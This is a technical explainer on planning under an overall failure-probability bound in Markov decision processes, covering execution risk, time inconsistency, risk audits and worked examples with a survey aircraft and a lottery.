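# Uneven conditional risk and time inconsistency under an overall bound on failure probability

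## What an overall failure bound promises

An overall failure bound is an upper limit on the probability that an agent fails at some point during a run. The agent may be a delivery robot, an underwater vehicle or a program that keeps an aircraft clear of other traffic, and failure may mean a collision or the loss of the vehicle. Someone sets the bound, say at 5%, and a planner searches for the most rewarding way to act that keeps the failure probability, as computed before the run starts, at or below 5%.

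A 5% bound on the overall probability of failure limits the average risk over all the ways the run could go, so the agent may face a risk far above 5% in some circumstances if it faces a lower one in others. An agent that pauses partway and plans again from where it stands, with the same 5% bound, may also reject the plan it began with.

### States, policies and beliefs

Planners usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP consists of:

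- a set of states, each describing the world at one moment (the vehicle's position and battery charge, for instance);
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each such step.

"Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent starts in a state $s_0$ and acts for $n$ steps. Some models instead run forever and discount future rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1.

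*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) divides states into safe states and failure states. Its motivating example is a vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, where the most interesting samples may lie close to obstacles. A collision would mean losing the vehicle, so the paper treats entering any failure state as the end of the mission. This assumption simplifies much of what follows.

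A history is everything the agent has done and observed so far, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_t)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action after every possible history. Unlike a route, it includes instructions for circumstances that may never come up, such as "if the current pushes the vehicle north of the ridge, turn back". Some policies randomise, giving probabilities over actions instead of a single action. A decision point is a history at which the agent must choose an action, and a branch is the set of all continuations of one history.

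Often the agent cannot see the true state. It then keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and its history consists of actions and observations. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a rover in a cave. The rover starts with a belief of 0.5 that tunnel A is rocky, and its sensor reports the terrain correctly 80% of the time. After a reading of "rocky", Bayes' theorem gives

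$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

The mathematics changes little when states are hidden. In *Chance-Constrained POMDP Planning with Learned Neural Network Surrogates*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues treat the belief as the state, which again gives an MDP.

### The planning problem

With these pieces the problem reads

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{total reward} \,\Big|\, s_0, \pi\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{failure at any time} \mid s_0, \pi) \le \Delta,$$

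where $\Delta$ is the overall bound. The literature calls the condition on the right a chance constraint, or a joint chance constraint when it covers all the time steps together. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as a limit on the probability that any one of the visited states is unsafe. The "any one of" matters. If an agent runs a 1% risk of failing at each of 100 steps, given that it has survived so far, then its chance of failing somewhere along the way is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

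The older alternative is to subtract a penalty for failure from the reward and to tune the size of the penalty until the agent behaves acceptably. The trouble is that nobody knows in advance which penalty yields which failure rate. A bound on probability avoids the tuning, and Moss and colleagues point out that industries such as aviation and finance often state their requirements as target failure probabilities anyway. On a standard benchmark in which an agent has to work out its own location, they swept the penalty of one planner between −10 and −1000 to trace out what it could achieve. Their planner with an explicit 1% target failed at a rate of 0.01 and earned more than the penalty-based planner's trade-off curve offered at that risk. (They measured this over 100 episodes, so a 1% rate corresponds to a single failure and the figure is rough.)

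### Prior risk and execution risk

The quantity inside the constraint is the prior risk, the probability of failure over the whole run as computed at the start. An operator who watches the vehicle three hours into its mission has a different question: how likely is it to fail from here on? That is the execution risk, also called conditional risk. In the notation of Ayton and Williams, for a history $h_t$ without a failure in it,

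$$\text{prior risk} = er(s_0, \pi) = P(\text{failure at some step } 1, \dots, n \mid s_0, \pi),$$

$$\text{execution risk} = er(h_t, \pi) = P(\text{failure at some step } t+1, \dots, n \mid h_t, \pi).$$

The prior risk is the execution risk of the empty history. Both depend on the policy, including the parts that apply later. When states are hidden, an agent may not know whether it has already failed. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) gives a systematic way to define and compute execution risk in that setting.

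The law of total probability ties the two quantities together. Fix a time $t$ and sort all runs by their history up to that time. Then

$$er(s_0,\pi) = P(\text{failure by time } t) + \sum_{h_t \text{ safe}} P(h_t \mid s_0,\pi)\; er(h_t,\pi).$$

If we assign risk 1 to any history that already contains a failure, the right-hand side is the average risk across branches, weighted by the probability that the run enters each one. The overall bound restricts only this average. A branch that the agent enters one time in a hundred contributes only a hundredth of its execution risk to the total.

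Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, illustrate the point with a coin. A robot has to keep its probability of collision within $\varepsilon$. It flips a fair coin. On heads it takes a path with collision probability $1.5\varepsilon$, and on tails a path with collision probability $0.5\varepsilon$. Its prior risk is

$$0.5 \times 1.5\varepsilon + 0.5 \times 0.5\varepsilon = \varepsilon,$$

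so the policy meets the bound exactly. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the robot runs a 7.5% risk every time the coin lands heads, and anyone who audits it before the flip has to pass it.

Bounding the average risk still limits how often the agent can reach high-risk decision points. Of the runs that reach a point with execution risk $r$ or more, at least a fraction $r$ end in failure, so the agent can reach such points with probability at most $\Delta / r$. Under a 5% bound, at most 10% of runs can reach a point where failure is more likely than not, and at most 5% can reach a point where failure is certain. Without further knowledge of the problem, the bound guarantees nothing stronger.

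Whether the robot can be faulted for its behaviour on heads depends on what else it could have done. The lowest achievable risk at a decision point is the smallest execution risk that any policy could attain from there, and the avoidable risk is any excess over it. If heads means a sudden storm and the safest remaining path has a risk of $1.5\varepsilon$, the robot was unlucky and its avoidable risk is zero. If the $0.5\varepsilon$ path was also available on heads, and the policy passed it over for more reward, at least $\varepsilon$ of the risk is avoidable. The prior risk is the same in both cases, so a bound on it cannot distinguish them. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) attributes this problem to planners usually imposing the constraint at the root of the tree of possible futures, where safe and unsafe trajectories from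 very different branches are averaged together. Axelrod and colleagues respond by requiring the limit to hold under every sequence of observations, which is one of several possible remedies.

Limiting the average risk is appropriate for some uses. A company that makes 10,000 identical delivery runs and cares only about its total losses can expect at most 500 failures under a 5% bound, however the risk is divided among branches. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) describes the suitable application similarly, as one in which the system returns to its initial state after each run and the operator repeats the run indefinitely. That description does not fit a single expensive vehicle, or a passenger who is on board when the coin lands heads.

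### Failure probability as an expected cost

Much of the relevant theory concerns constrained MDPs, in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a threshold. The cost might be energy, wheel damage or delay. A bound on failure probability is a special case of this constraint, so the theory applies even though it is not stated in terms of failure probabilities.

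Suppose that failure ends the run. Charge a cost of 1 for the step that enters a failure state and 0 for every other step. The total cost of a run is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not, and the expected value of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1. So

$$P(\text{failure at any time} \mid s_0,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \bar{C}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0,\pi\Big],$$

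where $\bar{C}$ is the new cost. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022) uses exactly this conversion to plan meetings between a drone and a ground vehicle. The same step works from any later history, where execution risk becomes the expected cost still to come. Results about how constrained MDPs distribute expected cost over branches are therefore also results about how failure bounds distribute risk.

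One way to get the conversion wrong is to penalize every entry into an unsafe state when the run continues after a failure. The expected total penalty is then the expected number of entries, which may be much larger than the probability of at least one. A robot that enters a forbidden zone ten times in 1% of its runs, and never in the rest, has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.1. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard fix, which is to add a binary variable to the state that records whether the agent has ever been unsafe, so that only the first entry is penalized.

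Discounting causes a different error. Many papers on constrained MDPs multiply a cost $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 100 then counts as about 0.37 of a failure. If all of a policy's failures came at that step, it could fail in nearly 14% of runs and still meet a discounted bound of 5%. A discounted bound is a legitimate constraint, but it does not bound the probability of failure, and a theorem that relies on $\gamma < 1$ needs to be checked before anyone applies it to a bound that does.

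The conversion also does not turn every probability constraint into a plain limit on an existing cost. Suppose total energy use may exceed some budget with probability at most 5%. Limiting expected energy use does not enforce this, since an average of 10 units can come from 10 units in every run or from 1,000 units in one run out of a hundred. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) handles such requirements by adding the remaining budget to the state. Running out of budget then counts as entering a failure state, so its probability can again be computed step by step.

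### Uneven risk and changed plans

The coin example raises the question of how widely execution risk varies between branches and how much of this unevenness is avoidable. One can answer it by inspecting a fixed policy, without assuming that anyone reconsiders it partway through.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if, at every stage and given the history so far, the rest of the policy is still optimal. In an MDP without constraints, optimal policies are time consistent because Bellman's principle implies that a policy that is best from the starting state is also best from every state it can reach. A constraint that applies only at the start can make an optimal policy time inconsistent.

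The classic demonstration is due to Moshe Haviv (1996), and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses it in detail. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over the long run. With probability one half, it lands in a region where it has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it arrives at a state $y$ and chooses between action $a$, which earns $10 per step, and action $b$, which earns $20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time. An agent planning from the start cannot choose $b$, because its average time in bad states would be $0.5 \times (20\% + 10\%) = 15\%$. Yet an agent that started at $y$ under the same limit would choose $b$, because 10% is within the limit, and so would an agent that reached $y$ and solved the problem again from there.

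Here the original plan is more cautious than the replanned one, but in the cave example of Ho and colleagues it is more reckless. Rocky terrain does 10 units of damage to the rover's wheels, and the expected damage must not exceed 5. The initially best plan sends the rover into tunnel A even after a reading of "rocky", when the expected damage there is 8. A planner that starts again after that reading picks the rock-free tunnel B.

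Unevenness and time inconsistency often occur together, as they do in the cave, but risk can be uneven without time inconsistency. For example, a policy under a 5% bound might have an execution risk of 4% in one branch and 1% in another, and earn the most reward available in each branch at any level of risk. An agent that replans on entering either branch then has no reason to change course.

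## Computing the risk that remains at each decision point

To see how a policy distributes its risk, an auditor has to know the execution risk at every decision point the policy can reach. If the agent can see its state and the auditor has the transition probabilities, the auditor can compute these risks in one pass through the model, from the last step back to the first.

### Working backwards from the end of the run

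Fix the policy, and suppose that failure ends the run. Let the state include the step number, so that the same position with ten steps left and with five steps left counts as two states. After the last step nothing more can go wrong, and the execution risk is 0. From any earlier safe state $s$, the agent can fail in two mutually exclusive ways: on the very next step, or later, after first arriving in some safe state $s'$. Hence

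$$er(s) = P(\text{failure on the next step} \mid s) + \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} P(s' \mid s)\, er(s').$$

The auditor evaluates this at the last decision points first, then works backward one step at a time. The value at the start is the prior risk.

Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, prove a version for driverless cars in which each state has its own failure probability $r(s)$:

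$$er(s) = r(s) + (1 - r(s)) \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\, er(s').$$

The factor $1 - r(s)$ appears because only a run that survives $s$ can fail later. *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs with Durative Actions* (Khonji and Khalifa, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a grid. Its quickest route crosses two cells, and at each of them it slips into a fire with probability 0.1. The risk of the route is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, so it satisfies a bound of 0.2 but not one of 0.1.

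Now consider a survey aircraft that flies two legs under an overall bound of $\Delta = 0.04$. It crashes on the first leg with probability 0.01. If it survives, it finds clear weather ahead with probability 0.8 and bad weather with probability 0.2. The policy is to fly the second leg either way, at a risk of 0.005 in clear weather and 0.12 in bad weather. Averaged over the weather, the second leg has a risk of

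$$0.8 \times 0.005 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.028,$$

and the prior risk is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.028 = 0.0377$. The policy meets the bound, but an aircraft that finds bad weather flies on at three times the bound.

The auditor also needs to know how likely the agent is to reach each situation, which takes a second, forward pass. The aircraft reaches the bad-weather decision with probability $0.99 \times 0.2 = 0.198$. Alyassi and Khonji show that multiplying the probability of reaching each state safely by the probability of failing there, then adding up the products, gives the same prior risk as the first pass.

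How long this computation takes depends on what information the policy uses. If it uses only the state and the step number, 1,000 positions and 100 steps make 100,000 table entries, which a computer can handle easily. If it uses the whole history, the table needs an entry for each history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Alyassi and Khonji avoid this growth by merging all histories that end in the same state at the same step. Merging helps much less in the Europa mission of Ayton and Williams, where every sample the vehicle takes changes its predictions about the terrain, so few histories lead to the same state.

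The backward pass has to begin at the end of the run, even if the planner looks only a few steps ahead. Ayton and Williams warn that a planner with a short, moving lookahead can guarantee the bound within that lookahead but leaves out any later risk unless it has an estimate of it. An auditor who stops at the same horizon will also leave out the later risk.

### How much of the risk is avoidable

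A risk of 0.12 in bad weather could be a fault in the policy or simply a fact about bad weather. The lowest achievable risk settles which. It obeys the same recursion, with a choice of action at each state:

$$er_{\min}(s) = \min_a \Big[ P(\text{failure on the next step} \mid s,a) + \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} P(s' \mid s,a)\, er_{\min}(s') \Big].$$

This is an unconstrained MDP whose only objective is survival, so Bellman's principle applies and one backward pass solves it.

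Suppose that turning back in bad weather has a risk of 0.03, and that in clear weather nothing is safer than flying on. Suppose also that the aircraft has to take off. Then the audit gives:

| Decision point | Chance of reaching it | Execution risk | Lowest achievable risk | Avoidable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 | 0.0377 | 0.0199 | 0.0178 |
| Clear weather | 0.792 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
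| Bad weather | 0.198 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Nearly half of the prior risk is avoidable, and all of the avoidable part comes from one decision. In larger problems the auditor can trace avoidable risk to its origin in the same way. Define the excess risk of an action as the amount by which it raises the risk above the minimum when the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Subtracting the second recursion from the first then gives

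$$\text{avoidable risk at } s = \text{excess risk of the action at } s + \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} P(s' \mid s) \times \text{avoidable risk at } s'.$$

At launch the excess is zero, and the avoidable risk is $0.198 \times 0.09 = 0.0178$, inherited entirely from the bad-weather decision. (A planner has a reason to accept this. The overall bound charges it for only about a fifth of the 0.09, and the aircraft brings back its survey data.)

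The result depends on which actions the model contains. If it omits an emergency landing, the audit will count some risk that a pilot could have avoided as bad luck. However, the auditor often does not need the exact minimum, because a single alternative with a known risk gives a lower bound on the avoidable risk. If turning back has a risk of 0.03, for example, at least 0.09 is avoidable.

### How the risk moves during a run

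Write $M_t$ for the probability that the run contains a failure, given the history up to time $t$. While the agent is safe, $M_t$ is its execution risk, and after a failure $M_t$ equals 1. In this notation the backward recursion becomes

$$M_t = \mathbb{E}[M_{t+1} \mid h_t].$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. In the flight example, $M$ starts at 0.0377. After the first leg and the weather report, $M$ is 1 with probability 0.01, 0.005 with probability 0.792 and 0.12 with probability 0.198, so its expected value is still 0.0377. New information can raise or lower the risk, but an agent that keeps to its policy cannot expect a change in either direction. If the agent changes its policy partway through, the equation no longer holds.

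The earlier limit on how often runs can reach high-risk points also follows from the martingale property, and this second proof shows when the limit is exact. Pick a level $c$ and follow each run until $M$ first reaches $c$ or the run ends. Stopping a martingale by such a rule leaves its expected value unchanged, so the average of $M$ at the stopping time is still the prior risk, which is at most $\Delta$. In runs that reached the level, $M$ is at least $c$ when they stop, and in all other runs it is at least 0. Therefore

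$$c \times P(M \text{ ever reaches } c) \le \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(M \text{ ever reaches } c) \le \frac{\Delta}{c}.$$

This is Ville's inequality. It holds over the whole run at once, so it applies to an operator who monitors the risk continuously and reacts to its highest value, as well as to one who checks at a single moment.

For the flight with $c = 0.12$, the limit is $0.04 / 0.12$, or 33.3%. The true figure is 21.2%, made up of the 19.8% of flights that meet bad weather, the 1% that crash on the first leg and the 0.4% that crash in clear weather. The crashes count because a crash makes $M$ jump to 1. The limit is loose partly because of those jumps and partly because the flights that never reach 0.12 carry some risk.

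In some problems, the bound on the chance of reaching $c$ holds with equality. *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli, 2013) models a vehicle subject to continuous random noise, and uses the same martingale to adjust the vehicle's risk tolerance as information arrives. In such a model $M$ moves continuously, so it cannot jump over $c$, and by the end of the run it is 0 or 1. If the prior risk is below $c$, the stopped value is therefore exactly $c$ or 0, and the chance of ever reaching $c$ is exactly the prior risk divided by $c$. With a prior risk of 4%, 8% of runs will at some point be as likely as not to fail. This is true of every policy with that prior risk, including the safest available. So a high execution risk at some point in a run is poor evidence of a reckless policy, and the avoidable part of that risk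 is much better evidence.

The overall bound also limits the risk on any single branch. A branch with probability $p$ and execution risk $r$ adds $p \times r$ to the prior risk. This product cannot exceed $\Delta$, so $r \le \Delta / p$. For bad weather the limit is $0.04 / 0.198$, or about 0.20. But the rest of the flight uses 0.014 of the bound, which lowers the limit for bad weather to $0.026 / 0.198$, or 0.13. The policy's risk of 0.12 in bad weather is close to this maximum.

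When $p$ is at most $\Delta$, the limit is 1 or more and rules out nothing. Suppose bad weather came on 2% of the surviving flights instead of 20%, and that flying into it meant certain loss. The prior risk would be

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times (0.98 \times 0.005 + 0.02 \times 1) = 0.0347,$$

which is *lower* than before. The policy would pass with more room to spare, although it sends the aircraft to certain destruction whenever the weather turns.

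### When the agent cannot see whether it has failed

So far the agent has known its own state, so, as Ayton and Williams note, there has been no need to ask whether an earlier state was already a failure. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent has only a belief about its state, so the question matters. For example, an underwater vehicle may drift into a protected zone and continue for hours without detecting it.

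In RAO\*, a search algorithm for POMDPs with a bound on failure probability, Santana and colleagues handle this by conditioning, at every step, on the agent having been safe so far. Let $b$ be the belief conditioned on safety at all earlier steps, and let $r(b)$ be the total probability that $b$ gives to failure states now. Then

$$er(b) = r(b) + (1 - r(b)) \sum_{o} P_{\text{safe}}(o \mid b, \pi)\, er(b_o).$$

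To evaluate it, the auditor:

1. reads $r(b)$ off the belief;
2. deletes the failure states from $b$ and rescales the rest so that it sums to 1;
3. applies the policy's action to this safe belief, and computes the probability $P_{\text{safe}}(o \mid b, \pi)$ of each possible observation $o$;
4. updates by Bayes' theorem on each observation to get $b_o$, and repeats.

Unlike the version for visible states, $er(b)$ includes the chance that the agent is currently in a failure state, because its state is uncertain.

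Santana and colleagues presented this derivation as an improvement on how earlier work on constrained POMDPs handled chance constraints. That work uses expected costs, which overstate the failure probability when a run can incur them repeatedly. Suppose the underwater vehicle has probability 0.1 of being inside the protected zone at step 1 and stays in the same place at step 2. Its probability of ever being inside is 0.1. Assigning a cost of 1 to each step inside gives an expected cost of $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. Applying the recursion without deleting the failure states gives $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. That calculation was correct for the grid robot, which could slip again in its second cell, but the vehicle has no new chance of entering the zone at step 2. Once the auditor deletes the failure states after step 1, the remaining belief has the vehicle outside with certainty, and the recursion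 returns $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$.

Adding up the failure probability at every step never understates the risk, so a planner that does this gives up reward but stays within the bound. Leaving the failure states in the belief is worse, because it can either overstate or understate the risk. For example, if vehicles inside the zone at step 1 always drift out again and 20% of those outside drift in, the faulty recursion gives a failure probability of 0.262, below the true value of 0.28.

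Conditioning on safety also changes how likely each observation is. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm 80% of the time inside the zone and 20% of the time outside. If the agent believes it is inside with probability 0.1, it should expect an alarm with probability 0.26, but the recursion has to weight the alarm branch by 0.2, the alarm probability for a vehicle that is still safe. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* identifies this as a serious complication for algorithms, because the rewards and the risk depend on two different distributions over future observations. If failure destroys the vehicle, a vehicle that still receives readings must have survived, so the two beliefs coincide and the complication disappears.

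When states are hidden, the martingale $M_t$ becomes the probability, given the observations, that the run contains a failure at any time, past or future. The limits $\Delta / c$ and $\Delta / p$ then hold as before.

Hidden states make the lowest achievable risk harder to compute, so planners often use estimates. RAO\* uses an estimate that never exceeds the true risk, so it can safely discard any branch whose estimate exceeds the risk bound. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* points out that an action that passes this test may still violate the bound. An auditor who treats such an optimistic estimate as the minimum will overstate the avoidable risk. Comparing the policy with a concrete alternative can understate it but not overstate it, so the two results bracket the true value.

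Even a correct execution risk is an average over the states the agent might be in. A figure of 0.12 may mean a 12% risk in each of them, or certain failure in 12% of them and no danger elsewhere. A better sensor would help a lot in the second case. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) treats uncertainty about the current state as a source of risk separate from the risk of the whole trajectory. It proposes judging each action by the worst fraction of the states that the belief allows, which also accounts for the severity of the harm.

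### Estimating the risk by simulation

Many models are too large for exact recursion, and some exist only as simulators. In these cases, the auditor can run the policy $N$ times and estimate the risk from the fraction of runs that fail. If the true probability is $q$, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$. When $q$ is small, reducing the standard error to a tenth of $q$ takes about $100/q$ runs, or roughly 10,000 for a risk of 1% and a million for a risk of 0.01%.

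Showing that a risk is below some level takes fewer runs than estimating it, provided that no failures turn up. An auditor who sees no failures in 299 runs can say with 95% confidence that the risk is under 1%, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Showing that the risk is under 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose guarantee for averages, requires far more runs, about 18,400 for an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, because it does not use the fact that $q$ is small.

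These numbers apply to the prior risk. Only the runs that enter a branch can be used to estimate the execution risk there. Of 10,000 simulated survey flights, about 1,980 meet bad weather, which is enough to estimate the execution risk of 0.12 to within about 0.015 with 95% confidence. But if the branch were an icing event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per flight, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 runs entered it. Collecting 1,000 runs with icing would require simulating about ten million flights from launch.

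To fix this, the auditor can start the simulator inside the branch, at the moment icing begins, and run the policy for the rest of the flight 1,000 times. If the state is hidden, each run starts from a state drawn at random from the belief at that point. Multiplying the fraction of runs that fail by a separate estimate of the probability of icing gives the branch's contribution to the prior risk. This method requires a simulator that can start from any history. It also requires someone to have thought of icing, because runs that start inside known branches won't reveal a missing branch, however many there are.

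An auditor can sometimes stop testing a policy before completing all the planned runs. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* uses early stopping with sampled sequences of observations, and the same arithmetic applies to counting failures. If an auditor plans 1,000 runs and accepts a failure rate of at most 5%, the policy fails the test at the 51st failure and passes at the 950th success, because the remaining runs cannot change the result. Stopping early gives the same result as completing all 1,000 runs, but that result describes only the sample. A policy with a true risk of 5.5% would still pass about one time in four, so an auditor who wants confidence about the true risk needs to set the maximum accepted failure rate below the bound.

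Searching for the worst branch introduces a further error, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 1,000 branches each have a true risk of 4% and the auditor simulates each one 100 times, about seven will show an estimated risk of 10% or more by chance alone. The auditor should therefore simulate the worst-looking branches again with fresh runs before reporting them.

### What an audit should report

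The report has to include the prior risk, because the bound applies to that risk. The average execution risk across branches equals the prior risk, so reporting it as well adds no information.

It is more useful to report the largest execution risk at any reachable decision point, along with the history that leads there and the probability of that history. An operator who reads "0.12, after a bad weather report, on 19.8% of flights" knows what to look out for. The maximum alone can mislead, because a sufficiently detailed model of any dangerous activity will contain a point where the execution risk is near 1 under any policy. For an aircraft, one such point is the loss of both engines.

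The distribution helps show how common risks near the maximum are. For a few levels $c$, the auditor can report the probability that a run ever reaches an execution risk of $c$ or more, alongside the upper bound $\Delta / c$. Runs that jump straight from low risk to failure are worth counting separately, because an operator watching the risk would have had no warning.

For each high-risk point, the report should give the avoidable risk, the alternative that would avoid it, and the reward lost by choosing that alternative. For the survey flight, the avoidable risk in bad weather is 0.09. Turning back would avoid it but lose the second leg's data. If the figures come from simulation, the report should also give the margin of error for each and the number of runs that entered the branch.

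## Why the best plan concentrates risk in some branches

An overall bound lets the planner choose how much risk to take in each branch. A planner that maximises reward takes more risk in branches where risk brings more reward, and the probability of a branch has little effect on this choice.

Suppose a run starts with a chance event, such as a weather report, that puts the agent in branch $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that nothing can fail before then. Let $V_i(r)$ be the highest expected reward available in branch $i$ at an execution risk of at most $r$. The planner has to choose a risk $r_i$ for each branch so as to solve

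$$\max \sum_i p_i V_i(r_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i r_i \le \Delta.$$

### Equal reward per unit of risk

Assume for now that each $V_i$ rises smoothly, with diminishing returns. Take a plan that uses the whole bound, and shift a small amount $\varepsilon$ of prior risk from branch 1 to branch 2. Since the agent enters branch 1 with probability $p_1$, its execution risk there has to fall by $\varepsilon / p_1$. The expected reward of the whole plan then falls by

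$$p_1 \times V_1'(r_1) \times \frac{\varepsilon}{p_1} = V_1'(r_1)\,\varepsilon,$$

and $p_1$ cancels. By the same calculation, the plan gains $V_2'(r_2)\,\varepsilon$ in branch 2, so the shift pays whenever $V_2'(r_2)$ is larger than $V_1'(r_1)$. In the best plan no shift pays, which means that

$$V_1'(r_1) = V_2'(r_2) = \dots = \lambda$$

for a single number $\lambda$, the marginal reward per unit of risk. (There are exceptions at the extremes. The slope can be below $\lambda$ in a branch that is already at its lowest achievable risk, and above $\lambda$ in one whose risk has reached 1.)

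For example, let the reward from taking risk $r$ be $30\sqrt{r}$ in a rich branch and $10\sqrt{r}$ in a poor one, with an overall bound of 5%. Setting the slopes equal gives the rich branch nine times the risk of the poor one, whatever the probabilities of the branches are. If the two branches are equally likely, the risks are 9% and 1%. If the rich branch has probability 0.1, they are 25% and 2.8%, and if it has probability 0.01, they are 42% and 4.6%. Both risks rise as the rich branch becomes rarer, because it uses less of the bound. At a probability of 0.01, its 42% risk uses only 0.4 of the 5 percentage points.

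*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) uses the same $\lambda$ to compute policies. Its algorithm subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ for every step in an unsafe state, solves the resulting unconstrained problem by dynamic programming, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the risk meets the bound, which typically takes 10 to 30 rounds. The penalty it finds is the same in every state, however unlikely the agent is to get there.

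### A lottery with four plans

Many decisions are choices between a few actions, so $V_i$ rises in steps and has no useful slope. Chow and Pavone (2015) give numbers for a small example of this kind, which they credit to Haviv, in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*. Someone wins a lottery with probability 0.1. After learning the result, they either squander their money or save it, and their overall probability of bankruptcy must not exceed 0.3.

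| | Squander | Save |
|---|---|---|
| After a win | reward 50, risk 1 | reward 30, risk 0.05 |
| After a loss | reward 20, risk 0.4 | reward 10, risk 0.2 |

Without randomising, there are four plans:

| After a win | After a loss | Expected reward | Prior risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | Save | 12 | 0.185 |
| Squander | Save | 14 | 0.28 |
| Save | Squander | 21 | 0.365 |
| Squander | Squander | 23 | 0.46 |

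The best plan within the bound squanders after a win and saves after a loss. It earns 14 and makes bankruptcy certain after a win. (Chow and Pavone print the equivalent of 12 as the optimal value, which is the reward for saving either way. But the plan worth 14 satisfies the constraint they write down.)

Taking risk adds more reward per unit of risk after a loss than after a win. Squandering after a win adds 20 to the reward and 0.95 to the conditional risk, or about 21 per unit of risk. Squandering after a loss adds 10 to the reward and 0.2 to the conditional risk, or 50 per unit. The planner still chooses to squander after a win, because squandering after a loss would exceed the bound. Saving in both cases already has a prior risk of 0.185, which leaves room for only 0.115 more. Squandering after a loss would add $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, while squandering after a win adds $0.1 \times 0.95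 = 0.095$. So the low probability of a win does matter here, because it keeps the added prior risk within the bound.

Loosening the bound can therefore make a branch much safer. Raising it from 0.36 to 0.37 cuts the risk after a win from 1 to 0.05 and increases the risk after a loss from 0.2 to 0.4. This is because the higher bound leaves room to squander after a loss, and the best plan is then to save after a win.

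Under a limit on variance, an agent can waste its good luck entirely, without even the enjoyment that the lottery winner gets from going bankrupt. In another example from Chow and Pavone, an agent pays either 0 or 10 in the first stage, with equal probability, and can then pay 10 in the second. The total would be 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is lower than 25, the agent's best plan is to pay 20 in the second stage whenever the first stage was free, so that the total is always 20.

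### What randomising changes

If the planner can randomise, it can save after a win and squander after a loss with probability $0.115 / 0.18$, or about 0.64, which brings the overall failure probability exactly to the bound. The expected reward rises from 14 to 17.75, and bankruptcy is no longer certain after a win. In this example, then, the bound led to extreme risk in the lucky branch only because randomisation was forbidden.

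Randomising doesn't always remove concentration. Suppose squandering after a win were worth 100 instead of 50. It would then earn about 74 per unit of risk, more than squandering after a loss. The best randomised plan would squander after every win and spend the remaining 0.02 of the bound on squandering after about one loss in nine. Bankruptcy would again be certain after a win, this time because squandering there earns the most per unit of risk.

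If deterministic policies are plotted with prior risk on one axis and expected reward on the other, randomising between two of them lets the planner reach any point on the straight line that joins them. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* uses this geometry to prove that an optimal policy never needs to mix more than two deterministic ones. In the lottery, these are the plan that always saves and the plan that squanders only after a loss. Mixing them gives an expected reward of 16.75 at a risk of 0.28, well above the 14 that the best deterministic plan earns there.

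This gap also affects planners that adjust a penalty. At any $\lambda$ above 50, the best lottery plan saves after both a win and a loss. Just below 50, it squanders after a loss and breaks the bound. No value of $\lambda$ selects the plan worth 14. A planner that tries different penalties and keeps the best deterministic policy within the bound would end up with a plan worth 12, and would never propose certain bankruptcy after a win. So whether a deterministic planner concentrates risk this way can depend on its algorithm as well as on the problem.

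#### What the coin hides

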